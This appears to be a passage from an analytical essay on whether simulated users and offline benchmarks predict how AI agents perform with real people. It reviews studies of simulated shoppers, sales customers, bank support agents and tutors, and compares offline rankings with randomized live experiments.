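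According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked AI assistants for help planning trips, meals or gifts, or learning a skill.

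| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Were polite | 5% | 99.8% |
| Average message length, in tokens | 37 | 178 |
| Own rating of the advice's practicality, out of 2 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

Human annotators who read the simulated conversations rated the advice 1.82 for practicality, so the simulated users rated even their own conversations too generously. The remaining gap between 1.82 and 1.57 is harder to explain. The simulated users may have made easier requests, or outside readers may be more lenient than people who need the advice. The assistants also differed, since people talked to models from several companies and simulated users talked only to OpenAI's.

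Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tried to simulate particular people. Forty participants described themselves in a survey and then each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers gave each participant's description to a language model, which repeated the tasks as that person's "digital twin". The twins matched the participants on whether they bought something with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1. Because every participant chose a product, a twin that always bought would have scored 1.

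Twins chose the same product as their human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases, though this is a strict test because people often have many suitable products to choose from. The twins also looked at more recommendations and were less satisfied with their choices, rating them 3.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for people. Wang and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction, so a developer can't correct for the bias of simulated users by subtracting a fixed amount.

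None of these errors would change a ranking if they favoured every agent equally. Evidence from real sales suggests that some don't.

### Customers who don't buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking service. Payment records showed that 793 ended in a purchase. Chen took 374 of them, stopped each at about three points, and had Claude write the parent's next message from the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent. Another language model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

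On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too keen for parents who later bought and 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted the sale in 25% of their messages, but simulated non-buyers did so in only 14%. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?"

Chen then told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested or impatient. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but buyers now appeared 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem, because the model still can't identify which parents should lose interest.

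Even a perfect simulated user would fail the standard behind this conclusion. Suppose that at some point in a conversation half of parents write "busy" and never buy, and the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulated user, which sees only the conversation so far, would write each reply half the time. It would seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, which is the pattern Chen found. Weighting the two groups by their real shares of the 2,790 conversations gives an average error of about 0.31 steps with the original prompt and 0.02 with the new one, so the new prompt may have worked well.

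The gap between real and simulated parents varied by sales tactic, which matters more for ranking agents. After the agent pitched the service, 45% of real messages showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5% and 4.7%. Using simulated parents would therefore help an agent that pitches constantly more than one that asks questions, and might reverse their order in an offline ranking. However, Chen didn't rank any agents, and the simulated figures come from the original prompt.

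### Whether role-players share these faults

Chen argues that paid role-players have a similar blind spot, because someone whose task is to book a flight never really decides against booking it, but Chen did not measure this.

Existing evidence suggests that human role-players don't share the stylistic faults of simulated users. The people studied by Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were also doing assigned tasks, but they wrote short messages and were seldom polite. A teacher who has taught hundreds of thirteen-year-olds should be even better at writing like a thirteen-year-old.

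Role-players may differ from real users in motivation. All 40 people in the shopping study ended up with a product, while most of the parents on the matchmaking site didn't pay. The comparison is loose, because the shopping tasks practically required a purchase and cost the participants nothing. But a role-player's brief usually assigns a goal in the same way.

Professional role-players are probably more patient than real users. An actor describing chest pain isn't frightened. A teacher playing a bored pupil can type "whatever" but has no upcoming exam and is paid to finish the conversation. Role-players may therefore stay with a tutor that real pupils would abandon, even without a minimum conversation length like Google's.

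A developer could test this by comparing role-played conversations with those of consenting pupils who use the same tutor for real homework. If a third of pupils leave within three messages and role-players never do, the role-play omits something that affects learning. If pupils and role-players resist, ask for help and give up at similar rates, the lack of a real exam matters less than it seems.

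### Offline predictions and live results

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an agent's lead in offline tests holds up in the field. The trial ran Javo, a sales agent from the author's own company, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent that used GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's human chat staff instead.

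Before the field results came in, Javo had scored 7.01 out of 10 on the sales benchmark built by Su and colleagues. The best general model scored 6.21. Human sellers with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, and those with at least five years' experience scored 6.88. Javo also outperformed the general model with real customers. Visitors who wrote to Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead than those who wrote to the GPT-5.2 agent (95% interval 16.9% to 26.3%).

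Javo's offline lead over people did not carry over to the field. The rate was 11.26% for Javo and 11.20% for the sites' own staff, whose median time in the job was about two years. Offline, Javo had led the less experienced sellers by slightly more than it led the general model. But the benchmark sellers were not the chat staff, who knew their own products and customers. Visitors could also see whether they would be writing to a person or an AI, so those who chose to write to one may have differed from those who chose to write to the other.

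Tannenbaum does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed, and some details need explaining. The plan allowed Javo to fall up to 10% short of human staff and still count as no worse, but the results use a 7% limit. The result passes both. The revenue figures are more puzzling. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent lowered revenue by about 6% compared with no agent. That is a large drop given that only 8% of visitors used the chat window. An independent trial would be especially valuable.

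#### Predicting many experiments at Meta

A single correct prediction about two agents is weak evidence. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, checked offline predictions against 113 comparisons from eight online experiments with an AI assistant at Meta. In each comparison, the company randomly gave some users a new version and others the current one, and measured how much they used the assistant over seven days.

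The main form of the offline method uses stored conversations instead of a simulated user. Each version writes one reply to each of 4,832 conversations, and a classifier estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula combines the difference in these estimates with other information, including whether the new version belongs to a stronger or weaker class of model. The researchers fixed the formula before the experiments began.

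| | Classifier alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise or fall in use | 72 | 75 |
| Matched a significant online result | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to a significant online result | 31 | 0 |
| F1 score | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The remaining predictions were for comparisons with no significant online result. Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between different classes of model, where the classifier alone predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 35 cases. In the 78 comparisons within a class, the formula's F1 was 66.7% and the classifier's was 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers mostly need to choose between versions of the same class, so the overall figure overstates how much the formula would help them.

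On another set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated method had an F1 of 72.4%. The company also used five other evaluators, including model-based judges, and the best of these reached 46.7%. An offline score can therefore predict live results poorly even when it is in regular use.

Li and colleagues also tried using a simulated user to continue each conversation for three more turns, which raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9% in an exploratory test. In a larger set of experiments, the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so it remains uncertain whether the simulated user helps.

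The researchers warn that engagement isn't the same as welfare. A pupil may return to a tutor because it helped or because they still don't understand the homework.

#### Screening agents at a bank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. The same automatic judge scored four versions of a support agent in simulated and real conversations, which isolates the effect of the simulated customers. The two rankings put five of the six pairs of versions in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.67). A random ordering of four versions would agree at least this well one time in six.

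The bank then used simulations to develop a new agent and later to choose a new model for it. In live experiments, the new agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 36.69 points compared with its predecessor. The new model raised the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for human help by 8.82 percentage points. The live tests covered only the selected versions, so they show that the bank found improvements but not that the versions it rejected were worse. The simulator's maker helped write the study.

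Simulated users may rank two options correctly but misjudge the size of the difference between them. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with a live test of two ways of ordering products on a shopping site. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in clicks, while two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated it. A company needs to know the size of an improvement to decide whether it is worth the cost.

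### Validating a professional preference test

To find out whether teachers' votes predict learning, a developer would first have teachers compare several AI tutors, then publish the resulting ranking. It would keep the tutors unchanged and randomly assign real classes to them, rather than individual pupils, because classmates share answers. After a few weeks, every pupil would take a test without AI help, marked by someone who doesn't know which tutor the class used. The developer would have to choose the test and the rule for comparing the rankings before seeing any results.

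The trial should include tutors that teachers ranked low, provided they are safe, because testing only the top-ranked tutor can't show whether the ranking was right. A hospital could run a similar trial that measures patients' outcomes, though it would need closer supervision.

| Study | Same systems offline and live | Prediction fixed first | Real users assigned at random | Professional votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
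| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not the analysis | Yes | No |
| Tannenbaum | Yes, except the human sellers | Yes, but not registered | Yes | No |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | Only the selected versions went live | Selection came first | Yes | No |
| *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* | No live comparison | No | No | Yes |

The field studies therefore measured outcomes but collected no professional votes, and Google's arena collected only the votes. Companies that already run live experiments could collect both with little extra work. Before each experiment, a panel of professionals would compare the two versions blind, and the company would record their choice. If the panel picked the version that did better in 16 of 20 experiments with a clear result, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would do at least that well only about once in 170 tries. The experiments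 would have to measure something the professionals are meant to judge, such as learning or recovery, because a panel of teachers could be right about teaching and still fail to predict which tutor pupils open most often.
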